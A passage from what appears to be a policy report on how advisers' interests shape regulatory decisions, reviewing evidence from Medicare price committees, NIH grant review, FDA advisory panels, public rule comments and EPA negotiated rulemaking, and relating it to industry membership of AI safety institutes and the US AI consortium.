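Chan and Dickstein then asked whether affiliation improved the information behind the prices. Soft information should pass more easily between people with similar interests, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Hard information should get worse, because a society that expects a friendly hearing has less reason to pay for a large survey.

The surveys did get worse with more affiliation. For each standard deviation increase, each society surveyed an estimated 33 per cent fewer doctors and received an estimated 41 per cent fewer replies. The size of the effect is uncertain, because affiliated proposals tend to come from several societies, which may share the work. After adjusting for the number of societies, the fall in doctors surveyed was about 15 per cent, and the fall in replies was too small to distinguish from chance.

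Soft information is harder to observe, so Chan and Dickstein looked at private insurers, which often base their own prices on Medicare's. Private prices followed Medicare's more closely when the change came from the committee. In those cases, a 10 per cent rise in Medicare's price went with a rise of about 9 per cent in private prices for the same procedure, compared with about 3 per cent for large changes from other causes. If insurers used Medicare's price only as a starting point for bargaining, the origin of the change shouldn't matter to them.

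Affiliation made a smaller difference. In a model that compared all the sources of price changes together, private prices moved by 6.4 per cent for every 10 per cent change from a highly affiliated proposal and by 5.2 per cent for a less affiliated one. Chan and Dickstein take this to suggest that affiliated proposals carry more information overall, despite the weaker surveys. Insurers also seemed to pay generally lower prices for procedures with highly affiliated proposals, as if discounting for bias, but this discount almost disappeared in comparisons within the same procedure.

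The evidence on information is weaker than the evidence on price, because private insurers following a price more closely is only an indirect sign that the price is right. Insurers don't know the true cost of an operation either, and two payers can agree on a wrong price. Doctors with allies on the committee might also be better at bargaining with insurers. Chan and Dickstein checked several other explanations, including that common procedures are easier to price, and their results held.

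Chan thinks bias can be worth tolerating. In *Medicare's blame game*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he argues that a price biased in a specialty's favour can still be more accurate than an unbiased but erratic one. Dessein's comparison involves the same trade-off, in which a small constant error is better than a large unpredictable one.

In his and Dickstein's model, as hard information becomes easier to produce, the best intermediary is one whose preferences are closer to the government's. An institute that can run its own tests on a model has less need of a sympathetic committee to draw out the developer's opinions. Company advisers should therefore be most valuable in areas where tests are immature, although their advice is also hardest to judge there. An institute should rely on them less as its methods improve.

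### Reviewers who know the work too well

Chan and Dickstein had no direct measure of whether a price was correct. The economist Danielle Li came closer to measuring whether judgments were correct in a study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score grant applications. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), she found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

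Her method is clearest in a 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, which covers almost 100,000 applications. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists attract more citations, so simply comparing related applicants with unrelated ones would have confused relatedness with quality. She instead compared applicants considered at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members were about as qualified as temporary ones but had more influence over the committee.

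She measured the quality of each application by counting citations to the papers that grew out of it. She could do this for rejected applications too, because applicants for these grants had often nearly finished the research and published it anyway. This let her separate expertise from bias. A knowledgeable reviewer can tell strong applicants from weak ones, so expertise should help the strong applicants and hurt the weak ones, while bias in favour of a field should help both.

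She found both patterns. In the draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as if the application's quality had been a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Related reviewers were also better at identifying strong applications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports her estimate that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 per cent. A funder might accept this modest loss to be fairer to newcomers.

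Li's theoretical model also covers yes-or-no decisions. If a reviewer's bias is below a certain limit, the committee follows the reviewer's recommendations, even though they include some projects it would reject if it knew what the reviewer knew. Above the limit, the committee ignores the recommendations and funds none of the related projects, including the good ones. An institute deciding whether an AI model has crossed a risk threshold is in a similar position. A developer's advice could be useful and still lead the institute to pass some models that should have failed.

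Reviewers can be harsher on people whose work is close to their own. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded reviews in which reviewers who were intellectually closer to an applicant gave harsher evaluations. Li also allows that reviewers may mark down people they see as competitors. An AI developer that advises on testing methods is also advising on its rivals' tests. A developer with closed models might recommend a lenient test for a danger that all models share and a severe one for a danger found only in open-weight models.

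Bias can also do damage that Li's estimate of quality leaves out. In Love's Kellogg School of Management article *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li points out that researchers who expect a funder to be biased against their field may put less effort into good research. A civil rights group might similarly stop developing tests for discrimination if it expected an institute to ignore them. The institute would then see few good proposals on the subject and could reasonably conclude that the science wasn't ready.

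### A price can be checked, a choice of harms cannot

Chan and Dickstein could compare Medicare's prices with those that private insurers paid, and Li could compare reviewers' scores with later citations. Both measures come from outside the committee, although insurers copy Medicare and citations partly reflect fashion. Some parts of an AI evaluation allow a similar check. If a developer says a token limit is too low, an institute with access to the model can raise the limit and run the test again. It can then learn how far to trust that developer's advice.

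Running a test again might expose a biased claim about it, but an institute has no similar way to check its choice of harms. Suppose that an institute tests for cyberattack and leaves out fraud. Losses from fraud might later prove large, but this wouldn't show that the choice was wrong, because nobody would know how much of the loss a test could have prevented. The institute would also have no test results on fraud to compare with the advice it had received. A biased recommendation about priorities could therefore go uncorrected for years.

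Crawford and Sobel's model doesn't fit this choice well either. It assumes that there is a true value, that the adviser knows it, and that the decision-maker knows the direction and size of the adviser's bias. A developer may well know its model's safety margin, but it doesn't know in the same way whether a hacked company network matters more than a thousand unfairly rejected job applications, because that depends on whose injuries count for more. Company expertise is therefore a good reason to consult developers about how to run a test, but a much weaker reason to let them influence which harms the institute tests for.

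## Do members' interests change what advisory committees recommend?

Advisers' interests seem to change some recommendations, though the measured effects are mostly modest and depend on the kind of tie. Chan and Dickstein found an effect on Medicare's prices, but the doctors who recommend those prices meet in private. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a better record of the panels of outside experts it asks whether to approve a drug. The experts disclose their financial ties to drug companies, and transcripts show how they voted.

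A notorious example came in 2005, when a panel considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56 per cent for members without ties. Without the first group's votes, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

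A single meeting can't show that the fees changed anyone's vote. Drug companies hire specialists, and a doctor who treats severe pain every day may think highly of a painkiller even without a fee. So researchers have looked for a pattern across many meetings.

### Taking out the votes of members with ties

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73 per cent of them, at least one voting adviser disclosed a financial tie to a company that the discussion could affect. Peter Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for revealing too little about its advisers, so he had no obvious reason to favour the agency.

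Only 76 of the meetings could be used to test for an effect on votes, because half of all the meetings dealt with general topics instead of a particular product and others ended without a suitable yes-or-no vote. At 43 of the 76, at least one member had a tie to the drug's maker or to a competitor. Lurie and colleagues recounted those 43 votes without the members who had ties. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, became more favourable at 8 and stayed the same at 4, but the outcome did not change at any of them.

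Supporters of the FDA praised this as proof that its rules were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. The newspaper also wrote that excluding the votes of members with conflicts of interest would not have changed the result of any of the 221 meetings, although most of those meetings had no vote to recount or no voter with a conflict.

The 31 smaller margins are weaker evidence of bias than they look. Excluding three members with ties from a 12–0 vote for a drug makes it 9–0, which shrinks the margin by three even though those members voted like everyone else. In some of the comparisons, up to half of the votes were unanimously in the drug's favour.

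But the recount can also miss influence, because it removes a member's vote but not the effect of what the member said. If a respected cardiologist persuades four colleagues to support a drug, those four votes stay in the count. The FDA considers a member's contribution to the discussion more important than the vote. The recount also leaves the seat empty, whereas a replacement without ties might have voted the other way.

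Lurie and colleagues then compared members who voted at the same meeting. Those with any tie were about 10 per cent more likely to support the drug than those with none (plausible range 3 to 17 per cent). Oddly, the effect came from members with ties to a competitor, who were about 20 per cent more likely to support the drug. Only 11 meetings could be used to study ties to the drug's own maker, too few to tell whether such ties raised or lowered support.

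A simulation gave a similar result. Each of its 100,000 trials randomly drew a vote for every member with a tie to a competitor, with the chance of a yes vote set to the share of yes votes among members without ties at the same meeting. The members with ties actually cast 36 yes votes in total. If their ties made no difference, they should have cast about 30, and almost certainly no more than 34.

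If money works through simple self-interest, an adviser paid by a rival of the drug's maker should want the drug to fail. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA's screening may have kept out the people with the strongest ties to the maker, or that any tie to industry may be a sign of a generally friendly attitude towards it. If the second explanation is right, rivalry between companies is a poor safeguard, because advisers with ties to different companies would tend to lean the same way.

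The FDA commissioned a more detailed study from the consultancy ERG. The study covered 2001 to 2008 and found no statistically significant link between members' ties and their votes, so by 2009 there was little evidence of an effect.

### Ties to one company or to several

The economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter thought earlier researchers had too few votes to detect an effect. Her 2014 paper, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She also separated members with ties only to the sponsor, the company that wants the drug approved, from those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

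She reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, and an odds ratio of 2 means that a member's tie doubles those odds. The last column below converts each ratio into the chance of a yes vote for a member who would otherwise be equally likely to vote yes or no.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
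| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sponsor's advisory board only | 4.97 | 83% |

The results are statistically significant for members with ties only to the sponsor, including those on its advisory board, but not for members with ties to several companies. Paid speakers for the sponsor alone and people with an ownership interest only in the sponsor also favoured the drug more often, according to The Milbank Quarterly's press release, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the drug than members with no ties.

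The figures don't quite establish that several ties cancel each other out. Working back from the published significance levels gives a plausible range of about 0.8 to 1.8 for the true ratio among members with several ties, which includes the 1.49 for members with only one. The advisory-board figure is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 15. The evidence that exclusive ties go with favourable votes is fairly good, and stronger than the evidence that multiple ties are harmless.

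The direction of cause is also uncertain. A company chooses its own advisory board and may well choose people who already like its drug and would have voted yes without the payment. A panel full of the sponsor's admirers is a problem for the FDA either way, but the cause matters more for reform, because banning the payments would not change the minds of people who sincerely believe in the drug.

These studies probably understate how much members' interests would change the recommendations of a committee with no screening. Federal rules bar members from meetings that could affect their financial interests, as GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) explains, although the FDA can grant waivers. The votes that Pham-Kanter analysed therefore came from people the FDA had already judged acceptable.

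### Rivals in the same room

Pham-Kanter's reassuring result concerns individual advisers with ties to several companies. The US consortium brings competing AI developers together, but each developer's engineers work for one company and depend on it far more than a professor depends on a speaking fee. FDA panels do include an industry representative, but that person has no vote. A consultancy that installs models from four developers is more like Pham-Kanter's advisers with several ties, because it would gain little from helping one developer at the others' expense.

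Rivalry can still help when a question divides the companies. Suppose a consortium task group compares two tests, one that favors Google's models and one that favors OpenAI's. Each company's engineers have a reason to find the flaws in the test that favors the other, so NIST would learn about the flaws in both. But if the question is whether all developers should face an expensive new test of manipulation, the companies share a reason to object. Adding developers to the group would then produce more objections but no more scrutiny of those objections.

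The COX-2 meeting resembled the second situation, since it dealt with a whole class of drugs and several makers had paid members of the panel. Lurie and colleagues also found that ties were more common at meetings on general topics (34 per cent of advisers' appearances) than at meetings on specific products (23 per cent). Disclosure was also worse at general meetings, where the transcripts gave no details for 60 per cent of ties, compared with 14 per cent at product meetings. Most of the consortium's work concerns general methods, so general meetings, though less studied, are probably the better comparison.

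### Who gets a seat

In the United States, politicians influence who sits on federal advisory committees. In 2017 there were 1,019 of these committees, with 77,614 members. In *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, Feinstein and Hemel (2020) used campaign donations to estimate the politics of more than a thousand randomly chosen members over 21 years. Committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones, even though the law requires them to be balanced.

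Feinstein and Hemel also found that agencies created and convened committees more often when the president's politics differed from those of the career staff. Under President George W. Bush, political appointees used a committee on childhood lead poisoning to carry out their agenda despite the staff's opposition. But under President Obama, career staff at the immigration enforcement agency blocked an advisory committee's attempts to reform family detention.

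These findings make it harder to claim that advisers steer an agency, because officials may appoint people who already share their priorities. This problem is more serious for a small appointed board, like Britain's, than for the US consortium, which NIST says it fills first come, first served. Donations also measure party loyalty, not financial stake. A Democratic donor could work for an AI developer or for a group that campaigns against one.

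The political scientists Steven Balla and John Wright were more hopeful. They argued in 2000 and 2001 that advisory committees can help Congress supervise agencies, since members from competing interest groups can raise the alarm when an agency strays from the law. In the 2000 chapter, they wrote that this requires a real mixture of interests on the committee and access to the agency's information for its members. The agency has a good deal of control over both. Feinstein and Hemel doubt that committees help Congress much in practice, because their members tend to share the president's politics.

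The US consortium has some of the mixture of members that Balla and Wright wanted, but NIST's limits on members' public statements make it harder for them to warn others about problems.

Karty (2002), in *Closure and Capture in Federal Advisory Committees*, looked for signs of improper influence by examining which committees had many interest-group members and closed their meetings. These signs were strongest in committees that Congress and an agency had created together, particularly some in the departments of Agriculture and Commerce. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, but the study is poor evidence about NIST today because Karty relied on correlations and warned that the pattern might be peculiar to a six-year period in which the number of closed meetings tripled.

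In his doctoral thesis, *Influence and information in U.S. bureaucracy*, Karty (2001) analysed a survey and concluded that balanced membership made committees much more effective, while openness made them somewhat less so. He reasons, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, that an agency may dismiss a one-sided committee's advice as "cheap talk", economists' term for messages that the sender gives up nothing to send. If a privacy group and a developer endorse the same test, the agency has more reason to believe them. Companies with sound technical advice might therefore benefit from sharing a committee with their critics.

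Seats for the public don't guarantee this kind of balance. FDA panels include a consumer representative and usually a patient representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, checked these members' affiliations at 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy organisation that took money from drug companies. At 11 per cent, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. The true figures may be higher, since Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that an organisation had no such donors when they couldn't identify any.

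They didn't test whether these representatives voted differently. A patients' group may also want a drug approved because its members are ill, whoever funds it. But the 38 per cent figure is a reason not to assume that every non-profit in the US consortium is independent of AI companies.

### Influence in writing

A company without a seat on an advisory committee can still comment on an agency's proposed rules. US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version, so researchers can compare the two versions. The earliest studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence. But *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and found that comments from businesses influenced final rules, while comments from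 others did not. Businesses also had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

That last result is some of the best evidence that an industry majority matters even where nobody votes. An official who reads twenty similar objections from companies and two from charities may reasonably suspect that the companies have identified a real problem. The result doesn't show that the official would be wrong. Businesses often have the data, and respondents to a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

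Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups whose requests they then rejected. He thinks they do this to protect a rule from legal challenge. Counting how often an agency mentions a company would therefore overestimate the company's influence.

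In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described another way a company can gain control of an agency's decision, which she calls information capture. An agency has to deal with the material it receives, and courts may overturn a rule if the agency ignores an important objection. A company with enough money can therefore exhaust everyone else by submitting more technical detail than the staff can digest or poorer groups can answer, even if all of it is true.

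*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Businesses wrote more than a quarter of the comments. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses did.

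Trade associations cited more sources than the companies they represent did, especially laws and government documents. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write from experience while their associations make the legal case. They also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but no group reliably cited itself more than the rest. Thirty-eight organisations, including companies, universities and civil society groups, accounted for over half of all self-citations.

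Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the idea that industry captures regulators with information. Their evidence on who cites what is good, but it doesn't fully test Wagner's argument. She worries about volume, and a comparison at equal length removes differences in volume. They also left out supplementary attachments, where a company might put hundreds of pages of technical material. A developer's most valuable information, such as an unpublished test result, may not appear as a citation. Few of the proposals have led to regulation, so Tran and colleagues couldn't test whether any of the evidence changed an official's mind.

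Their results show that universities and civil society groups cite far more evidence than companies do in public comments on AI. This undermines a common defence of industry-heavy membership, that companies bring the evidence while others offer only opinions. Companies' advantage is their private knowledge, which they may be more willing to share in a task group or under a testing agreement than in a document that competitors can read.

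### What seventeen experts suspected

For a broader study of AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how companies influence it. The table lists the channels the experts named most often.

| Channel | Experts who named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
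| Managing the information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status, which leads officials to defer to companies | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasises some goals at the expense of others. An AI safety institute could have the third problem even if no company ever asked it for a lenient test. For example, it might measure cyberattack risks very well and hardly look at anything else.

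Interviews are a good way to find out where influence might occur, because people who work in policy see meetings and phone calls that never reach a public file. Fifteen of the seventeen experts named agenda setting, which strongly suggests that it deserves study. The counts don't show how often each channel works, or how strongly. The seven experts who named the media may have watched companies plant stories, or they may have read the same articles about it. An expert can also mistake an official's own view for a company's influence, particularly if the official and the company already wanted the same thing. The interviews concerned US AI policy as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about the institutes.

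Later work has begun to describe some of the ways industry influences policy. Tran and colleagues quantified part of the information that reaches officials. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. Their argument is closer to the institutes' own work, much of which is producing voluntary guidelines. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examined how industry shapes the evidence and media coverage around AI policy. None of this work compares an institute's priorities under two different advisory memberships.

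### Questions that never reach a vote

Votes, appointments and rule changes leave records, but only after someone has chosen the question. An FDA panel might vote on whether a new drug works better than a placebo when nobody has asked whether it works better than a cheaper drug already on sale. If every member answered honestly, a comparison of members with and without industry ties would find no bias, yet leaving out the second question might benefit the sponsor more than any vote.

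The samples also favour questions that somebody took up. Lurie and colleagues could analyse votes at only about a third of the meetings, since the rest had no suitable question about a product. Tran and colleagues included only requests for comment that led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. If an agency asked about AI and fraud, received many objections from companies and dropped the subject without responding, that request would not be among their 40.

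Excluding people with ties can also leave questions unasked. When an FDA panel considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart, it had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict of interest. The panel backed the drug. Researchers can't learn from a vote count what a cardiologist would have asked, or what a member with ties persuaded the staff to leave out. For that, they would need earlier drafts of the agenda and some account of why each question was dropped.

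## What happens when affected parties negotiate a rule?

Negotiated rulemaking leaves a record of some things that a vote count omits. In this procedure, a US agency and the parties that a rule would affect bargain over its text before the agency proposes it. The agency then publishes its reasons, which can include the options the negotiators considered and dropped. The negotiators normally need unanimous agreement, so a single environmental group can block a deal that every company at the table wants.

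### From the convener to the final rule

Agencies began to experiment with negotiated rulemaking in the early 1980s, and Congress gave it a legal framework in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. Under the current version, *The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1996*, the head of the agency first decides whether a subject is suitable for negotiation. The tests include whether the rule would significantly affect only a limited number of interests, whether the agency could assemble a balanced committee, and whether that committee would probably agree within a fixed time. The agency may hire a convener, an impartial person who finds out whom the rule would affect, asks about their concerns, and reports on whether negotiation is feasible.

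The agency then publishes a notice that lists the issues, the interests and the people it proposes to represent them. The Act defines an interest as a group of parties that share a point of view or would be affected in similar ways, so one trade association might represent dozens of refineries. Anyone who would be significantly affected and feels unrepresented has at least 30 days to apply for a seat or nominate someone else. The committee has at most 25 members unless the agency head decides that it needs more. Members cover their own expenses, but the agency may fund travel, technical help and reasonable pay for a member who can't afford to take part and whose interest would otherwise lack adequate representation.

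A facilitator other than the agency's own negotiator chairs the meetings. Consensus means every interest agrees, unless the committee adopts a looser definition. The agency's negotiator has the same rights as the other members, so the agency has a veto too. If the members agree, they send the agency a draft rule. If they don't, they may report the points they settled, and any member may attach a statement.

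The agency normally publishes the agreed draft as its own proposal, and the public then comments on it as usual. The agency is supposed to use the agreement as far as the law allows, but *Negotiated Rulemaking Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), says the Act doesn't require it to publish the committee's text. Outsiders can still object in their comments and later in court, where judges don't have to give a negotiated rule extra deference.

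### The dispute over time and lawsuits

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested both promises on every federal negotiation he could find. By the end of 1996, agencies had announced 67 negotiations and finished 35 negotiated rules, which were fewer than one in a thousand of all the rules they issued. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had completed twelve, more than any other agency, so he compared those with its ordinary rules.

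| Measure | Negotiated EPA rules | Ordinary EPA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 2.8 years | 3.0 years |
| Median time | 777 days | 872 days |
| Share challenged in court | 6 of 12 (50%) | 35% |

The times for ordinary rules come from an earlier study of EPA's more substantial rules. The 35 per cent rate covers significant rules under two major statutes, on air pollution and hazardous waste. The rate for all EPA rules was about 26 per cent. Three more EPA negotiations were unfinished, and if EPA had completed them at the end of 1996, the average time for negotiated rules would have risen to 3.1 years. An earlier estimate that negotiation saved eleven months relied on only four negotiated rules, which turned out to be unusually quick.

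The figures on lawsuits were more surprising, because officials and scholars had repeated for years that opponents challenged 80 per cent of EPA's rules, a number for which Coglianese found no supporting analysis. A government review had claimed that negotiation cut the rate to 20 per cent. If so, the chance of six or more challenges to twelve rules would be about 2 per cent. At 35 per cent, the rate for comparable ordinary rules, the chance would be about 21 per cent. His data are therefore good evidence against the promised fall in lawsuits, but weak evidence that negotiation causes more of them.

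Coglianese's main critic was Philip Harter, whom FindLaw's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?* describes as widely recognised as the Act's principal architect. In 1997 Harter called the findings on time "meaningless", partly because an agency may publish its first notice about a rule long before it decides to negotiate. Coglianese answered that he had measured only from when the agency announced its plan to negotiate. Harter also objected that one of the slowest rules had been delayed by a change in the law, not by the bargaining. Coglianese accepted this but replied that new laws delay ordinary rules too.

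In 2000, Harter renewed his objections to the choice of cases and the measures. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, replied that Harter had no credible evidence for his further claim that negotiated rules were better. Coglianese has the stronger case on time and lawsuits, but a count of lawsuits is a crude measure of conflict. In one of the challenges to a negotiated rule on cleaner petrol, an oil company objected to the baseline EPA had assigned it, and EPA agreed to adjust the figure. The count would not distinguish a rule that drew only that complaint from one whose opponents wanted a court to throw it out.

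### What the negotiators thought of it

Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, argued that time and lawsuits were too narrow a test of negotiated rulemaking. They used Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin's interviews with about 100 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules and about 50 participants in six ordinary ones. Freeman and Langbein concluded that negotiation was better at producing information, helping participants learn and building trust. They also found that it made rules more legitimate, by which they meant more acceptable to the people who helped develop them.

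The interviews showed less difference between negotiated and ordinary rules on cost. In preliminary results that Coglianese reports, 85 per cent of participants in negotiated rules said the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, compared with 76 per cent for ordinary rules, a gap that was not statistically significant. Environmental groups rated negotiation lower than other participants did, and EPA officials rated it highest. Smaller groups had fewer resources for the talks, though Freeman and Langbein found little sign that this gave others undue influence. The burden was heavy even for industry. Ellen Siegler, who negotiated for the American Petroleum Institute, an oil trade association, called the process "extremely resource-intensive and stressful".

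Freeman and Langbein's definition of legitimacy leaves out everyone who wasn't involved in the negotiation. The petrol rule made haulage companies liable if the fuel they carried for refiners failed to meet the standard. Their trade association, which had no representative at the talks, sued. Interviews with the negotiators could have shown high satisfaction with the rule while the hauliers were preparing their case. Participants' ratings also can't establish that a rule reduced pollution, although participants may be good judges of whether they learned anything.

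### How thirteen negotiators defined a leak

The rule that Harter thought Congress had delayed also shows affected parties bargaining over a measurement. Chemical plants lose vapour through the seals of valves, pumps and pipe connectors. These leaks made up about a third of the industry's routine emissions of volatile organic compounds (carbon-based chemicals that evaporate easily). Under rules from the early 1980s, workers checked valves and pumps with a portable detector and had to repair any that gave a reading above 10,000 parts per million (ppm). Some plants later did much better than this, but EPA couldn't identify any single reason.

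EPA set up a committee in September 1989, a year before Congress passed the Act, and used much the same procedure, with Harter as facilitator. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Source Categories* (1992) lists thirteen seats. Companies and trade associations held seven, EPA and state, regional and local regulators held five, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, held one. Industry's share, 54 per cent, was close to the 58 per cent it holds in the US AI consortium. No seat went to a trade union or to people who lived near the plants.

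Much of the evidence came from industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had surveyed 33 production units, covering essentially every US producer of three chemicals. The Texas regulator brought results from plants that already had to repair leaks at 500 ppm, where between 0 and 3.6 per cent of valves leaked. The committee set aside the best results, which came from units that make phosgene, a highly poisonous gas. The surveys had found no leaks there, but those units shut down whenever a leak appeared. Members thought this impractical for large, connected plants, where emptying the equipment could release more vapour than the leak. Their reasoning is sensible, but excluding the phosgene units also removed the most demanding comparison.

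For valves, the members considered thresholds between 50 and 2,000 ppm. Some wanted a figure below 500, while others doubted that workers could reliably measure and repair such small leaks. They settled on 500, a twentieth of the old threshold, because the Texas plants had shown that it worked. They then tied the share of valves that could leak to how often a plant must inspect. They phased the rule in, and the table gives its final stage.

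| Share of valves leaking | Inspection of valves |
|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | Once a year |
| 0.5% to under 1% | Twice a year |
| 1% to under 2% | Every three months |
| 2% or more | Every month, or a quality improvement programme |

A plant above 2 per cent was therefore not breaking the law as long as it did the extra work. This was part of the bargain, and the American Petroleum Institute stated on the record that it understood the numbers to be stricter than they would have been if exceeding them had counted as a violation.

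The members also negotiated how to count leaking valves. Workers can't repair some valves without shutting down the plant, so the committee let plants leave these out of later counts, up to 1 per cent of all valves. Suppose a plant has 1,000 valves, of which 25 leak, and 10 of those are known to need a shutdown for repair. Counting all 25 gives 2.5 per cent, which would require monthly inspection or an improvement programme. The agreed formula gives about 1.5 per cent, so the plant inspects every three months.

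Another clause dealt with plants that remove valves. If the plant took out 300 sound valves and had 15 leaks among the remaining 700, its share of leaking valves would rise from 1.5 to 2.1 per cent, even though removing valves is an improvement. The committee let plants keep counting two out of every three valves they removed, so the share would be 15 out of 900, or 1.7 per cent. Some members had opposed full credit because a plant could use it to reach a target without fixing any leaks.

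Pumps were harder to settle because the data varied so much. The committee required repairs above 2,000 ppm for most pumps, but allowed 5,000 ppm for those that handle chemicals prone to turning into plastics. Industry representatives said these pumps couldn't meet the lower limit. The committee had little data to check this, so it relied on expert judgment. Company knowledge probably mattered most in this decision, where it was also hardest to verify.

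EPA issued the final rule in April 1994, five years after it announced the negotiation, though the bargaining took only about a year. The rule was stricter than its predecessor, but it is unknown whether EPA would have written a less strict one alone.

### What a veto does to the agenda

When every party has a veto, a clause survives only if each party prefers the whole deal to the outcome without a deal, which is usually a rule written by the agency alone. Suppose large chemical companies would accept any leak threshold of 300 ppm or more, and an environmental group would accept any threshold of 800 ppm or less. Any threshold from 300 to 800 ppm could pass. If an association of small producers joins and insists on at least 1,000 ppm, no threshold can pass.

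The negotiators could then drop the subject, exempt the small producers, or offer them something else in return. The leak committee did all of these on different points. It excused sites with 250 valves or fewer from monthly inspection, and it accepted strict numbers in exchange for mild consequences. It could not agree on whether the rule should cover research facilities. Some members thought frequent changes at these sites would make compliance difficult, while others pointed out that pilot plants can be large and have substantial emissions. The members agreed to leave the question to EPA, outside the negotiated text.

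Vetoes are also likely to favour things people can measure, because each side can see what it is giving up. The 500 ppm threshold was supported by a detector, a standard test method and working plants. But the veto doesn't explain why the committee measured leaks at the valve instead of, say, illness among neighbours. Congress had largely made that choice before the members met, by requiring standards based on the best available control technology.

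Agencies can also exclude a subject before they form a committee. The Act tells them to consider whether agreement is likely, which steers them away from the most divisive questions. Some of the negotiations they started still broke down. One party walked out of talks on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, and EPA took nearly seven years to finish that rule. *The Role of Courts in Regulatory Negotiation* (Harter, 1986) describes talks between four industries and four unions over workers' exposure to benzene, a subject that had already reached the Supreme Court. The parties made progress but reached no final agreement, and Harter thought the reasons lay largely outside the talks.

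Other evidence suggests that vetoes don't always narrow a rule. The leak committee started with eight chemicals. At EPA's request, it agreed to cover the manufacture of 396 chemical products, anticipating a new law that would list 189 hazardous pollutants. Industry had less reason to block the expansion because regulation was coming anyway.

Environmental groups gained from bargaining over a coal-fired power station near the Grand Canyon. In 1991 EPA proposed cutting the station's sulphur emissions by 70 per cent, averaged over 30 days. The groups wanted 90 per cent, averaged over three hours. After two months of talks, they and the station's owners agreed on 90 per cent averaged over a full year, and EPA adopted it. The groups gave up their averaging period, so the station could emit more on some days if it emitted less on others. These talks took place outside the Act's procedure, after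 EPA had published a proposal that neither side liked, which gave both sides a reason to look for something better.

### Why an AI consortium is different

The US consortium writes no binding rule and doesn't need consensus, so its members have no veto. This makes industry's majority more important than it was on the leak committee, where the only environmental group could block the deal with one of thirteen seats. A privacy group in the consortium can only try to persuade NIST's staff.

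Negotiated rulemaking also starts with a search for the people a rule would affect, and the agency can pay those who couldn't otherwise attend. NIST does neither for its consortium. But the consortium can work on a subject that divides its members. A task group could develop a test for discrimination even if half the companies disliked it, as long as NIST wanted the test and someone was willing to do the work.

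The larger difference is that EPA could regulate the chemical companies even if the parties didn't agree. The companies knew this, so they had a reason to accept 500 ppm. A developer that refuses NIST access to an unreleased model faces no such rule from NIST, so it has something like a veto. The drafting of the EU's code for general-purpose AI is a closer parallel to negotiated rulemaking, because the companies had to comply with a binding law whether or not they liked the code.

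## How did company participation shape the EU code for general-purpose AI?

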